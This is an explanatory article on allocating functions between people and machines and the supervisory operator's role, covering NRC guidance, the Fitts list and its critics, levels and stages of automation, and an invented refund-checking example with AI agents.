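# Dividing work between people and machines, and the job of the supervising operator

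## What function allocation and supervision are

Function allocation means deciding, as part of designing a system, which work people will do, which work machines will do, and which work they will share. Supervisory control is the job that often remains for a person, who sets goals for an automated system, watches it run and steps in when it goes wrong, while the machine does the moment-to-moment work. Airline pilots do this job when the autopilot is flying. Control-room staff do it in power stations and chemical plants, and office workers now do it for software that makes decisions by itself. Both subjects belong to human factors, the study of how well equipment suits the people who use it.

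### Functions, automation and allocation

Some of the most careful definitions come from nuclear power, where a designer has to show the regulator who or what will do everything that keeps the plant safe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a function in its 2012 review model for reactor designs as "a process or activity required to achieve a desired goal". Functions contain smaller functions. Protecting the public requires, among other things, removing heat from the reactor. One way to do this is to pump cool water in and let hot water out, which engineers call feed and bleed. Letting the water out depends on a relief valve that opens on demand. Designers can describe the upper levels of this hierarchy without deciding whether people or machines will do the work.

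The international ergonomics standard ISO 6385, as worded in the IADC Lexicon's *Allocation of Functions*, a drilling-industry glossary entry, treats function allocation as deciding whether people, equipment, hardware or software will carry out each function. The NRC defines it as assigning responsibility for accomplishing a function to personnel, to automation or to a combination of them. The difference matters to anyone who supervises, because a machine can carry out a function entirely by itself while a person remains responsible for making sure that it happened. The NRC's model is still current. *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) refers to the same 2012 version for the detailed review procedures.

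The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system that independently performs a function a human formerly carried out. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) argues that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it. The reactor manufacturer GE Vernova includes this change in its own definition of automation, which describes the operator as moving "into a supervisory capacity".

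If a pump stops and something has to respond within seconds, the NRC advises that the response should probably be automatic, because people are unlikely to recognise the failure and act so quickly. But somebody must still check that the automatic response occurred, notice if it is deteriorating, and do the job by hand if it fails. The NRC expects designers to count those duties as part of the allocation, alongside the functions for which people have the main responsibility. It also expects them to look at the total, since allocations that make sense one at a time can add up to a bad job. For example, automating every function that there is a good reason to automate may leave a person with many things to watch and hardly anything to operate.

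### The five supervisory tasks

The term "supervisory control" comes from a comparison with managing people, which Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back a summary of the results. How closely the manager has to be involved depends on how capable the staff are. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff.

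In the strict sense of supervisory control, the computer closes a control loop, in which sensors measure the state of something, a controller compares it with a target, and motors or valves push it back towards the target. The supervising operator, or supervisor, sets the starting conditions and adjusts them now and then. Sheridan and Hennessy also allow a broader sense, which covers computers that only process data for a display, or that turn a command into detailed movements without immediate feedback. The supervisor sees and acts only through the computer, and so may be unable to tell the two kinds of system apart. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest case of supervisory control is an elevator attendant who notices a passenger approaching and presses the button that reopens the doors.

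Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, divided the supervisor's work into five tasks: planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. An airline pilot does all five on a long flight.

The crew plans when it chooses a track and an altitude and decides which parts of the flight the automatic system will handle. It instructs the machine by entering the track into the flight control system. It then monitors the flight by comparing the instruments with what the aircraft should be doing, and makes small adjustments, such as a slightly lower target speed, while the autopilot keeps flying. Crews spend most of a modern flight this way. Sheridan and Simpson wrote in *Toward the Definition and Measurement of the Mental Workload of Transport Pilots* (1979) that airline crews already steered continuously by hand only during takeoff and the last stages of approach and landing. The crew intervenes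 when it breaks into the automatic loop, as when a pilot switches off the autopilot and turns away from another aircraft. It learns by using what it has experienced in its next plan. For example, pilots who have seen the autopilot handle a certain kind of turbulence badly will prepare differently the next time they expect it.

The tasks form a cycle, but some follow each other much faster than others. Monitoring and small adjustments affect each other almost at once. An intervention leads to new instructions after a longer delay, and lessons inform planning only at long intervals. Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's behaviour as more intermittent than continuous, and as relying more on thinking than on hand and eye. They mark monitoring as relevant in every plant mode: starting or stopping, running normally, dealing with a fault, and standing idle for maintenance.

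Sheridan's *Automation*, a short essay on the state of the field, later listed six tasks, with diagnosing added between monitoring and intervening. Even those who prefer the list of five should keep diagnosing in mind, because a pilot can know that something is wrong well before knowing what it is, and the right intervention usually depends on what the problem is.

### In, on and out of the loop

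Three phrases describe how a person is involved in a machine's actions. A person is *in the loop* when the machine cannot act until that person decides or approves. A person is *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop or correct it. A person is *out of the loop* when they no longer follow what the machine is doing, either by design or because their attention has lapsed.

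The last definition covers two situations. A designer can deliberately put someone out of the loop by building a system that nobody is meant to watch. A supervisor who is officially on the loop can also drift out of it when the work is dull, even if the equipment and job description stay the same.

Authors use "in the loop" and "out of the loop" in different ways. Sheridan and Simpson used "in-the-loop" for a person who controls the machine by hand, which is a narrower idea than approving its actions. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) found that many authors used "out of the loop" but had no consensus on its meaning. The paper proposed definitions based on whether the driver is in physical control of the vehicle and how much the driver is monitoring the situation. The phrases also have a separate history in weapons policy and law.

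### A great deal to know and little to do

The supervisor's job contains a puzzle. The supervisor must know a great deal and has little to do.

The supervisor has to understand the process, the automation that runs it, and how either can fail. Sheridan and Hennessy note that in nuclear plants, for example, electronics trigger the main emergency systems when something goes extremely wrong, but the supervisor must take the follow-up actions and handle the whole response to less threatening faults. They also record the belief, common in 1984, that people were far better than computers at handling nonroutine circumstances in complex plants, partly because nobody could write down the equations and criteria for such cases. Designers therefore automated what they could specify and left the rest to the supervisor, and the rest is likely to be the hardest part. The supervisor also has to do it without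 complete information, since no one can be aware of every event in a complex system that acts partly by itself.

Normal running, meanwhile, may demand almost nothing of the operator for hours. The NRC lists preventing boredom among the reasons for giving a function to a person, and it wants designers to minimise periods of underload as well as overload. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the conflict famous in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*.

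"Workload" is the usual word for what a job demands of someone, but people use it for several different quantities. The NRC uses it to mean the physical, cognitive and other demands that tasks place on staff. Sheridan and Simpson treated mental workload as a combination of effort, information processing and emotion in response to the task, which researchers can infer but cannot measure directly. They argued that it is distinct from both the demand of the task and the quality of the performance. Two people can perform equally well on the same task while one reports great effort and the other none.

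It is more useful to judge a supervisor's job by looking separately at the amount of activity, the amount of information and the difficulty of the rare decisions.

Activity is the easiest to count. Aircraft manufacturers use task timeline analysis, which lists every element of a task and how long it takes. It divides moving the wing flap lever into a spoken command and its acknowledgment; grasping, moving and holding the lever; watching the flaps extend; and reporting their position. For a crew in steady cruise, the list is very short. But the crew still has to keep track of fuel, engines, hydraulics, electrical power, cabin pressure and radio messages, which is a lot of information with hardly any activity. Rare decisions differ from both activity and information. Sheridan and Simpson describe how a rather dull spell of watching the autopilot can suddenly become a frantic effort to take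 over an unstable aircraft or avert a midair collision.

Average workload hides short periods of overload. A flight with six quiet hours and two desperate minutes has a low average, and so does a flight on which nothing happens. Sheridan and Simpson tried to find these periods by sorting tasks into those that must be done immediately, those that can wait about a minute, and those that can wait longer. They proposed watching for urgent tasks that coincide or that interrupt less urgent ones. This should catch the desperate minutes if they occur during observation, but it cannot be used to estimate the difficulty of decisions that have not yet come up.

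The distinction also explains how automation can make a job harder while reducing its workload. By 1979, according to Sheridan and Simpson, automation had definitely cut the work of flying by hand. But the pilot had become a "flight manager" who had to monitor a wide range of things, and airlines still expected that pilot to take over suddenly if necessary.

### An invented example: 240 refund claims

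In this invented example, a shop uses software agents (programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step direction) to decide refund claims. During an eight-hour shift, the agents decide 240 claims, an average of one every two minutes, and get two wrong. One supervisor is responsible for the results.

Checking one claim properly takes 90 seconds, so checking all 240 takes six hours. Alternatively, the software flags 24 claims as doubtful and the supervisor examines only those. These claims are harder to check and take five minutes each, or two hours in total.

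| | Check every claim | Check flagged claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the supervisor examines | 240 | 24 |
| Time for each | 90 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Total time | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| Share of the shift | 75% | 25% |
| Claims that nobody examines | 0 | 216 |

Flagging cuts the supervisor's workload, measured in hours, by two thirds. If the flags arrive evenly, the supervisor works for five minutes and then waits for fifteen, all day. But each decision now requires more information, because judging a doubtful claim may mean reading the order history, the customer's messages and the refund rules. Recognising a wrong refund, which is the decision that matters, is also no easier than before.

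The supervisor's role also differs between the two arrangements. If every refund waits for the check, the supervisor is in the loop for all 240 claims. If the software pays at once and the supervisor can reverse the payment, the supervisor is on the loop, but checking still takes six hours. With flagging, the supervisor may be in the loop for 24 claims and out of it for the other 216.

If the supervisor checks every claim, 238 of the 240 checks, more than 99%, should end in agreement with the software. The supervisor has to stay attentive through an average of 119 correct decisions for each wrong one. Flagging can greatly increase the share of wrong decisions among the claims the supervisor opens, to one in twelve if both mistakes are among the 24 flagged claims. But if both are among the other 216, the supervisor can spend two hours carefully checking the flagged claims, judge them all correctly,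 and find neither mistake. The supervisor would be unable to tell that shift from one in which the software made no mistakes.

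## Deciding which functions go to people and which to machines

The shop in the refund example could have ended up with either of its two designs by accident. One common shortcut is to automate everything the software can handle and leave the rest to a person. Another is to give each function to the person or the software, whichever is cheaper. Both shortcuts divide the work without anyone designing the person's job.

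A more careful designer works in six steps:

1. List the functions.
2. Fix the ones that law or safety assigns to a person or a machine.
3. Compare how well people and machines would perform the others.
4. Allocate each function provisionally.
5. Examine the jobs that result.
6. Revise the allocation, and do so again whenever the system changes.

### Listing the functions and fixing the mandatory ones

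For each high-level function, the NRC asks designers to state its purpose and the conditions that show it is needed. They must also say which readings show that the function is available, is operating, is achieving its purpose, and can stop. In a reactor, a flow reading shows that water is moving, but only a recovering water level shows that the flow is achieving its purpose. A supervisor needs both readings. Similarly, a payment record shows the shop that its software has paid a refund, but not that the customer was owed one.

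For some functions, the designer has no choice. *Function Allocation* (2025), a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, starts by asking whether complete automation is mandatory, for example for safety, and whether it is achievable. If the answer to either question is no, there is work to divide. In *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions*, Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983) ask of each function whether a machine must do it, whether that is technically feasible, whether a person must do it, and whether a person could. They ask which would be better only after answering those questions. Their checklists of reasons to rule people out include radiation, extreme temperatures, noise and lack of oxygen, as well as limits on human strength and reaction time.

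This order stops a comparison of abilities from overriding a rule. Suppose the shop's bank requires a person to authorise every refund above $500. That function goes to a person even if the software would make fewer mistakes, and the designer has to find time for it in the supervisor's day.

### Price's decision matrix

Pulliam and colleagues score people and machines separately because both can be good, or bad, at the same task. They point out that both can sort objects by size at low speed, and that neither is well suited to weighing many competing values. Their decision matrix, usually named after co-author Harold Price, is a chart with expected human performance along the bottom and expected machine performance up the side. Each function is a point on the chart, and its position suggests what to do with it.

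| Expected human performance | Expected machine performance | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Acceptable | Give it to the machine |
| Acceptable | Unacceptable | Give it to a person |
| Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Redesign the function, or include it only as a last resort |
| Much the better of two acceptable options | Acceptable | Prefer a person |
| Acceptable | Much the better of two acceptable options | Prefer the machine |
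| Acceptable | Acceptable and about equal | Decide on other grounds, such as cost, workers' preferences or experience with proven designs |

In the shop, working out a refund clearly suits the machine. A person and the machine might be about equally good at reading an ambiguous message from a customer, and if so, the shop can choose between them on cost. Perhaps neither can tell from a message alone whether a parcel arrived broken. The shop could redesign that function by asking customers for a photograph.

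The matrix has no numbers. Each axis combines many variables that the authors thought were hard to measure, and they noted that there was hardly any standard data on how well people perform mental tasks. Designers have to use expert judgment, so two experts may well put the same function in different places. The matrix still makes their disagreement more specific, because they have to say whether they disagree about the person or the machine. Designers may also depart from the result because of cost, law or workers' preferences.

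### Examining the jobs that result

Pulliam and colleagues treat the first allocation as a hypothesis. The NRC's options for this step range from manual control to full automation, with shared operation, operation by consent and operation by exception in between. The next section discusses this choice. The NRC also wants designers to record the reason for each allocation. Besides capability, the reason may be operating experience, regulation, technical feasibility or cost.

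Pulliam and colleagues then test the hypothesis by asking whether a person can meet the performance requirements, whether the costs are acceptable, whether the job is satisfying, and whether the person has enough "cognitive support", meaning information about what the automation is doing and some activity that makes the person use it. Someone who controls a plant by hand has to keep an up-to-date mental model of it to decide what to do next, but automation removes that need. They argue that people who only monitor learn more slowly, have less accurate mental models and are less effective in an emergency.

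One example is a small leak of reactor coolant. An automatic device keeps the coolant at a set level by drawing on the reserves, so the supervisor notices nothing. When the alarms finally sound, the supervisor first tries to increase the flow from the reserves, not realising that the device has already used them up. The device worked correctly, and a person might have been able to handle the emergency. The allocation failed because no person or machine was assigned to tell the supervisor about the reserves.

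The designer returns to an earlier step when problems like this appear. The NRC expects plants to keep the analysis current until they are decommissioned, because a modification can affect work that seems unrelated. For example, new automation may put several systems under one controller or have them share power or data lines, which changes what the staff need to know to diagnose a fault.

### The 1951 Fitts report

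The comparison in the third step needs some view of what people and machines are good at. The best-known view comes from Fitts (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. The psychologist Paul Fitts edited this report, and he and nine other psychologists wrote it to plan research for the US Air Navigation Development Board. They began with four roles that people might have in future air traffic control:

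- **Fully automatic control.** Nobody operates the system, and people only build and maintain it.
- **Automatic control with human monitoring.** People watch, maintain and calibrate the machines, and take over in an emergency.
- **Semi-automatic control.** Machines do most of the work, but people routinely perform certain critical functions.
- **Primarily human control.** People do most of the critical tasks, with better displays, computers and communications to help them.

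To help choose between these roles, the psychologists compared people with "present-day machines". Their 11 statements became known as the Fitts list.

| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Performing repetitive, routine tasks |
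| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling relevant facts at the right time | Reasoning deductively, including computing |
| Reasoning inductively | Handling highly complex operations, meaning doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Some of these statements rested on measurements. For example, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to start levelling the aircraft once they could see their instruments, and an automatic pilot would have responded much faster. The authors called other statements little better than informed opinion, and warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do. The summary at the front of their report even has a slightly different list, with six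 abilities on each side and no mention of judgment.

Fitts and his co-authors considered more than whether a person or a machine would perform each function better. They concluded that people's tasks should be interesting in themselves and should keep them active, because activity keeps people alert, informed and in practice. They also looked at how equipment affected teamwork and training. In most air traffic control centres, the new boards for tracking flights stood where the assistant could not see what the controller was doing. The assistant could therefore give less help and learned little about the controller's job, and Fitts and his co-authors thought the government might soon have to set up special training schools.

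Their most striking advice, given 32 years before Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*, was to use "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines broke down. They reasoned that an emergency controller cannot make intelligent decisions without understanding the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it. The monitor must therefore stay alert and informed all the time, but monitoring is one of the worst kinds of work for keeping anyone alert.

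They proposed instead that machines monitor people. For example, equipment could prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already worked much this way, with people keeping traffic moving and largely automatic machinery guarding against collisions.

The authors presented their doubt about human monitors as a hypothesis and asked for it to be tested in places such as power plants and military lookout posts. They acknowledged that people did monitor electrical substations, and that in special cases a person might be the more dependable monitor. The chairman of the committee that commissioned the work wrote in his foreword that some readers would question the claim. Anyone who cites the list to support giving machines the routine work and people the job of watching them has overlooked the authors' doubt that people are good monitors. Later sections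 cover the evidence that researchers have since gathered on human monitoring.

### Objections to comparing people with machines

Fitts later turned against the list. According to de Winter and Dodou (2011), he wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make one, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". Their paper, *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defends the list but also collects the main arguments against it.

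In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts in every version of the list but objected to comparing people with machines at all. To make the comparison, a designer has to describe the function in terms that fit both. But an engineer who has an exact description of a function can usually build a machine to perform it, and eventually the machine will perform it better than a person. The comparison will therefore keep favouring machines, and people will be left with the functions nobody has managed to describe. Jordan thought designers should treat people and machines as complementary and ask how each could make up for what the other lacked.

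Fitts had seen the same difficulty a year earlier. He wrote that if we cannot build a machine that performs a function as well as a person does, that only shows how little we understand about psychology. De Winter and Dodou reply that the 1951 list credits people with abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning. This reply was weak even in 2011, because the same paper mentions that machine learning had brought inductive reasoning to computers. A machine may be able to learn an ability from examples even if nobody can describe that ability exactly.

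Alphonse Chapanis, one of the 1951 report's ten authors, also criticized the list. De Winter and Dodou cite his 1965 paper, in which he argued that the list leaves out much that matters in a real decision, such as cost, social values and what the person needs from the job, and that it goes out of date as machines overtake people at more tasks.

In 2002, Sidney Dekker and David Woods raised the more fundamental objection that people and computers do not have fixed strengths and weaknesses for a designer to match up. They argued that a machine changes the work left to people, which creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. The "substitution myth" is critics' name for the belief that a machine can replace a person in one function without changing anything else.

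The refund shop could easily fall for this myth. Suppose its supervisor has checked every claim for years and is very good at spotting doubtful ones. The shop gives the easy claims to the software and leaves the doubtful ones to the supervisor. But the supervisor may have learned to recognize doubtful claims by seeing hundreds of ordinary ones, which a new supervisor will never see. The chart of functions still has "judge doubtful claims" in the human column, although the new supervisor may be worse at it.

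Dekker and Woods recommended asking how to make automated systems good "team players" instead of asking who does what. Gavan Lintern replied that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously propose to abandon function allocation. Somebody still has to decide whether the refund software can send money by itself, and advice to make the software a team player does not settle that. Lintern's reply shows that designers cannot avoid allocating, but not that comparing abilities is a good way to do it or that the work will stay the same afterwards. The substitution objection is therefore most useful in the fifth step, when the designer examines the new jobs, and it is a good reason never to skip that step.

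*Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998) summarises a debate at the 1997 meeting of the main US human factors society. The motion was that nobody could ever rationally allocate functions between people and machines. Harold Van Cott and Richard Pew spoke for it, and Woods and Peter Hancock spoke against it.

### Does the list predict what gets automated?

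De Winter and Dodou defend the list mainly by arguing that it is a scientific theory, meant to explain or predict which functions get automated, and that critics have wrongly judged it as instructions for engineers. It is simple, makes definite claims, and applies to many kinds of work. More detailed methods take in more of the circumstances, but often apply to only one kind of system or work only in a laboratory.

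De Winter and Dodou argue that the list's predictions have held up well. In aviation, robotics and driving, machines generally took over the routine and repetitive work, while people kept diagnosis, planning and decisions. A 1997 review they cite found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating functions.

This seems a fair description of automation up to 2011, though de Winter and Dodou support it with examples rather than a count of how many allocations the list predicted correctly. However, a theory that predicts what engineers will automate cannot show that they chose well. The list predicts that machines will do the routine work and people will be left with the difficult remainder, which is the pattern that worried its authors in 1951. De Winter and Dodou sometimes move from prediction to advice, as when they write that a function must be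 automated if the machine surpasses the human.

### The human column in late 2026

The list compared people with the machines of 1951, so each statement in the human column needs checking again.

*Detecting faint light and sound.* The human eye can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night, but modern detectors can register single photons. People no longer outperform the best instruments at this task, although a person with good eyes may still be cheaper.

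*Perceiving patterns.* De Winter and Dodou reported in 2011 that computers had surpassed people at recognising faces and at lip-reading under certain circumstances. AI systems now also routinely transcribe speech and describe photographs. They still misread some pictures that people find easy, so whether people or machines do better depends on the pattern.

In 1951 a machine could try only the solutions its designer had planned. AI agents now write new programs, detect when those programs fail, and try something else. People keep more of their advantage in improvising when the work is physical, such as repairing an unfamiliar pump in a cramped space.

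*Long-term memory and recall.* Computers have long stored more than any person could, but they were poor at finding the relevant fact in an unfamiliar situation. Language models with access to search are now good at this. However, experienced staff often know a great deal about a particular plant or customer that nobody has recorded, and the models cannot retrieve it.

*Inductive reasoning.* The authors meant the way scientists form new principles from masses of data. Machine learning is induction from data, and AI systems now contribute original results in mathematics and science. Designers can no longer reserve a function for people simply because it requires inductive reasoning.

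*Judgment.* Fitts and his co-authors used this term for the ability to draw on past experiences that resemble the present situation but don't quite match it. AI systems can do this well in many fields, but unevenly, and they can sound as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. This entry probably needs case-by-case testing more than any other.

What machines are good at has changed too. Jordan summed up the old contrast by saying that people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible. An AI agent built on a language model is flexible, but it may handle the same refund claim differently on two occasions. Designers therefore can't assume that such an agent will be as reliable at routine tasks as the machines Jordan described.

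Designers should therefore compare a particular system with particular people on the actual task, and repeat the comparison when the system changes. They may also have reasons to give a function to a person even if a machine does it better. The NRC accepts that a person may need to perform a function to maintain situation awareness (perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next) in case they have to take over. That reason still applies when the machine improves, as long as a person might have to take over.

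### A test with people and a robot

Few experiments have tested the list's advice directly. Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025), in *Fitts' List Revisited*, tested it on simulated blending, in which a worker smooths damage off a surface such as an aircraft fan blade. The work requires moving the tool to the right place and pressing it with the right force. The list suggests that a person should guide the tool and a robot should supply the force.

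The 26 participants (22 men) held a tool on the end of a robot arm above a screen that showed three damaged patches. Pressing on a patch gradually removed it, but pressing anywhere else created new damage, which the researchers called overblending. Each participant did five trials under each of four allocations, in varying order.

| Who positions the tool | Who applies the force | Main results |
|---|---|---|
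| Person | Person | The baseline for comparison |
| Person | Robot | Rated most useful and satisfying; less physical demand than the baseline, but no better performance |
| Robot | Person | More overblending than when the roles were reversed; the most frustrating allocation |
| Robot | Robot, with the person supervising | Fastest, with the least physical demand; participants felt they had little autonomy and were not very useful |

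When the person and the machine each had one function, the allocation that the list favours led to less overblending, frustration and physical demand than the reverse, and participants felt more autonomous, useful and engaged. The two allocations took about the same time. Giving up control of position reduced people's sense of autonomy much more than giving up control of force.

Mol and colleagues conclude that this supports applying the list to physical work with robots. The result fits the list, but it could also be because participants disliked following a machine that would not adapt to them, whatever its skill at positioning. When the robot moved the tool, it followed its own path at a speed the researchers had set, and the person had to react to it. Performance was also best when the robot had both functions, but the researchers had tuned that condition to work near the limit of what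 a person could physically achieve, so it is weak evidence about whether people or robots are generally better at positioning.

In the supervised condition, the robot left the damaged area at fixed points, and the person had to press a button to stop it. Participants rated this arrangement second for acceptance, although they felt less useful than when they guided the tool. However, they had only a few short trials, with errors that the researchers had planted to keep them engaged. Their task was very different from that of a supervisor who watches a reliable robot for a whole shift.

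### Looking at the work between people and machines

If Dekker and Woods are right that a machine changes the work around it, the designer needs a way to see those changes. One approach is to measure the allocation as a whole, and Pritchett, Kim and Feigh developed measures for this. They distinguish taskwork, the work needed to reach the goal, from teamwork, the extra work of coordinating. Every division of taskwork creates some teamwork. Each person or machine must be able to perform all of its functions together, including the teamwork.

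Their measures include each party's workload, how often the automation interrupts the person, and whether a person is responsible for a function that another person or a machine has the authority to perform. The refund software, for instance, has the authority to pay 216 claims that nobody examines, but the supervisor is responsible for the results. A list of functions would not reveal this mismatch. Other problems appear only when the designer simulates the work over time. Twenty-four flags spread evenly across a shift are manageable, but if twelve arrive in the last half hour, the supervisor has an hour of checking to do in thirty minutes.

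Interdependence analysis is a closer examination of single functions. It comes from coactive design, a method Matthew Johnson and colleagues published in 2014. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) use a modified version in *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function*. In their version, the analyst rates every team member twice for each function, once as the performer and once as a supporter of whoever performs it.

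| Colour | As performer | As supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it without help | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do part of it, and needs support | Support is necessary |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Suppose the refund software and the supervisor are both rated yellow as performers of "judge whether the claim is genuine". Under the matrix, this would be a near tie, and the shop would decide on cost. The support column adds information about how each could help the other. The software could make the supervisor more reliable if it can find similar past claims, and the supervisor could make the software more reliable by telephoning the customer. Each kind of support creates a design requirement. The supervisor must be able to see which past claims the software used, and the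 software must be able to request a call and wait for the answer.

Baber and colleagues try their version on a simulated maze that four software agents with different roles must escape. A red square is a token for the agent that collects tokens, but a trap for some of the others. An agent that reports a red square must therefore explain what it means, and this communication is itself a function that someone has to perform. The researchers want the allocation to change during a mission as the agents' trust in each other rises and falls, a possibility that a later section covers.

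The researchers also turn the colours into scores, from three for green to zero for red, and add them up for each agent. The totals can mislead a designer, because the collector and a general-purpose agent both score nine as performers even though only the collector can gather tokens. The scores are also assumptions that the researchers chose for the simulation. The maze demonstrates how to carry out the analysis, but it provides no evidence that using the analysis helps people and machines work better together.

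## Choosing how much the machine does at each stage

After deciding that a person and a machine will share a function, a designer still has to choose how much of it the machine will do. The refund software could gather the customer's past orders and leave the rest to the supervisor. It could also recommend a decision, or pay the customer and tell the supervisor afterwards. Researchers describe these arrangements with scales of automation, and have run experiments on how people perform as the machine does more.

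### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed ways for people to control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. It lists ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. Parasuraman and colleagues restated the list in 2000, and most later authors use that version. The right-hand column here applies it to the refund shop.

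| Level | What the computer does | In the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The supervisor decides the claim and pays it by hand |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The software lists a full refund, a part refund, a replacement and a refusal |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It removes those that the shop's rules exclude |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends a full refund |
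| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It pays when the supervisor clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It pays after ten minutes unless the supervisor objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It pays and sends the supervisor a note about every payment |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | It pays, and the supervisor can look up the payment |
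| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | It pays, and reports only the payments it rates as unusual |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It pays, and the supervisor can neither see nor stop it |

The supervisor is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6. If the supervisor is away, no refunds go out at level 5, but all of them go out at level 6. At level 7 the supervisor is still on the loop if the shop can reverse a payment. At levels 8 and 9 the supervisor may never learn that something needed correcting, and at level 10 the supervisor is out of the loop by design.

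A single system can work at several levels at once. In the flagging arrangement described earlier, 24 claims a day could wait for the supervisor at level 5 while the other 216 go through at level 8 or above.

### Four stages of a task

The ten levels mostly cover choosing an action and carrying it out. But before anyone can decide a refund claim, someone has to find the order and work out what probably happened to the parcel. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A hospital, for example, could let a computer make the whole diagnosis and still leave the choice of treatment to a doctor.

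Here are four designs for the refund shop.

| Design | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting the action | Implementing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case file | Software collects orders, messages and photographs | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Score | Software | Software estimates the chance that the claim is false | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Recommendation | Software | Software | Software recommends, supervisor approves | Software pays |
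| Automatic payment | Software | Software | Software | Software |

The degree of automation rises with each row, because the software does more at one or more stages and no less at any other. Other pairs of designs have no clear order. For example, one program might analyse claims thoroughly but suggest no actions, while another analyses them roughly but suggests a few. Nobody has a unit for weighing more thorough analysis against work at a later stage, so it makes no sense to ask which program is more automated.

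### What 18 experiments found

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, on how increasing the degree of automation affects people. They expected more automation to improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails. They named this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of a system that helps surgeons navigate during an operation in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). The more the system does, the faster and more accurately the surgeon should work, but the worse the surgeon should cope when the system makes a mistake.

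The researchers found 18 experiments that had compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported effect sizes, so the researchers used rankings instead. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work lowest, and then by result, such as how well people performed. In the ranking by result, they gave two conditions different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant. They then calculated how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1.

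Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation. If performance improves significantly at each step, tau is 1. If only the highest degree differs from the other two, tau is about .82. If there are no significant differences, the experiment counts as 0. The researchers averaged these values across the experiments.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Results as automation increased |
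|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | Better in 12, worse in 1, no effect in 3 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | 9 | −.337 | Worse in 5, better in 1, little or no effect in 3 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | Lower in 6, higher in 2, no effect in 4 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | Lower in 5, higher in 2, no effect in 4 |

All four averages are in the direction the researchers predicted, but only the benefit to routine performance is well supported. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction. Even so, the result for workload just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .056), and the result for situation awareness just passed it (p = .049). A two-tailed test would double these p-values, leaving routine performance as the only significant result of the four.

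The averages also don't measure the size of any effect. An average of −.337 does not mean that performance fell by a third. An experiment with two conditions scores 1 or −1 whenever the difference between them is significant, however small, and 0 if it had too few participants to detect a real difference.

Onnasch and her colleagues found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without harm. Endsley and Kiris, whose 1995 experiment a later section describes, had suggested that intermediate automation might keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the harm.

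### The boundary between analysis and action

The trade-off did seem to become much steeper when automation selected an action as well as gathering or analysing information. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the average correlation with routine performance rose to .68, and the average correlation with performance after a failure fell to −.90. The researchers suggested that people who choose their own actions have to keep up with the situation, so they are better prepared when they have to work alone. They advised designers to keep people involved in selecting and implementing actions wherever manual takeover is a serious concern.

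The figure of −.90 comes from only two experiments, because the other four did not measure performance after a failure. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reported one of them. The same three researchers had published the other a year earlier, and two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis. The meta-analysis team looked for the boundary only after calculating the overall results. The boundary is plausible and has an explanation behind it, but other laboratories should test it before designers treat it as a rule.

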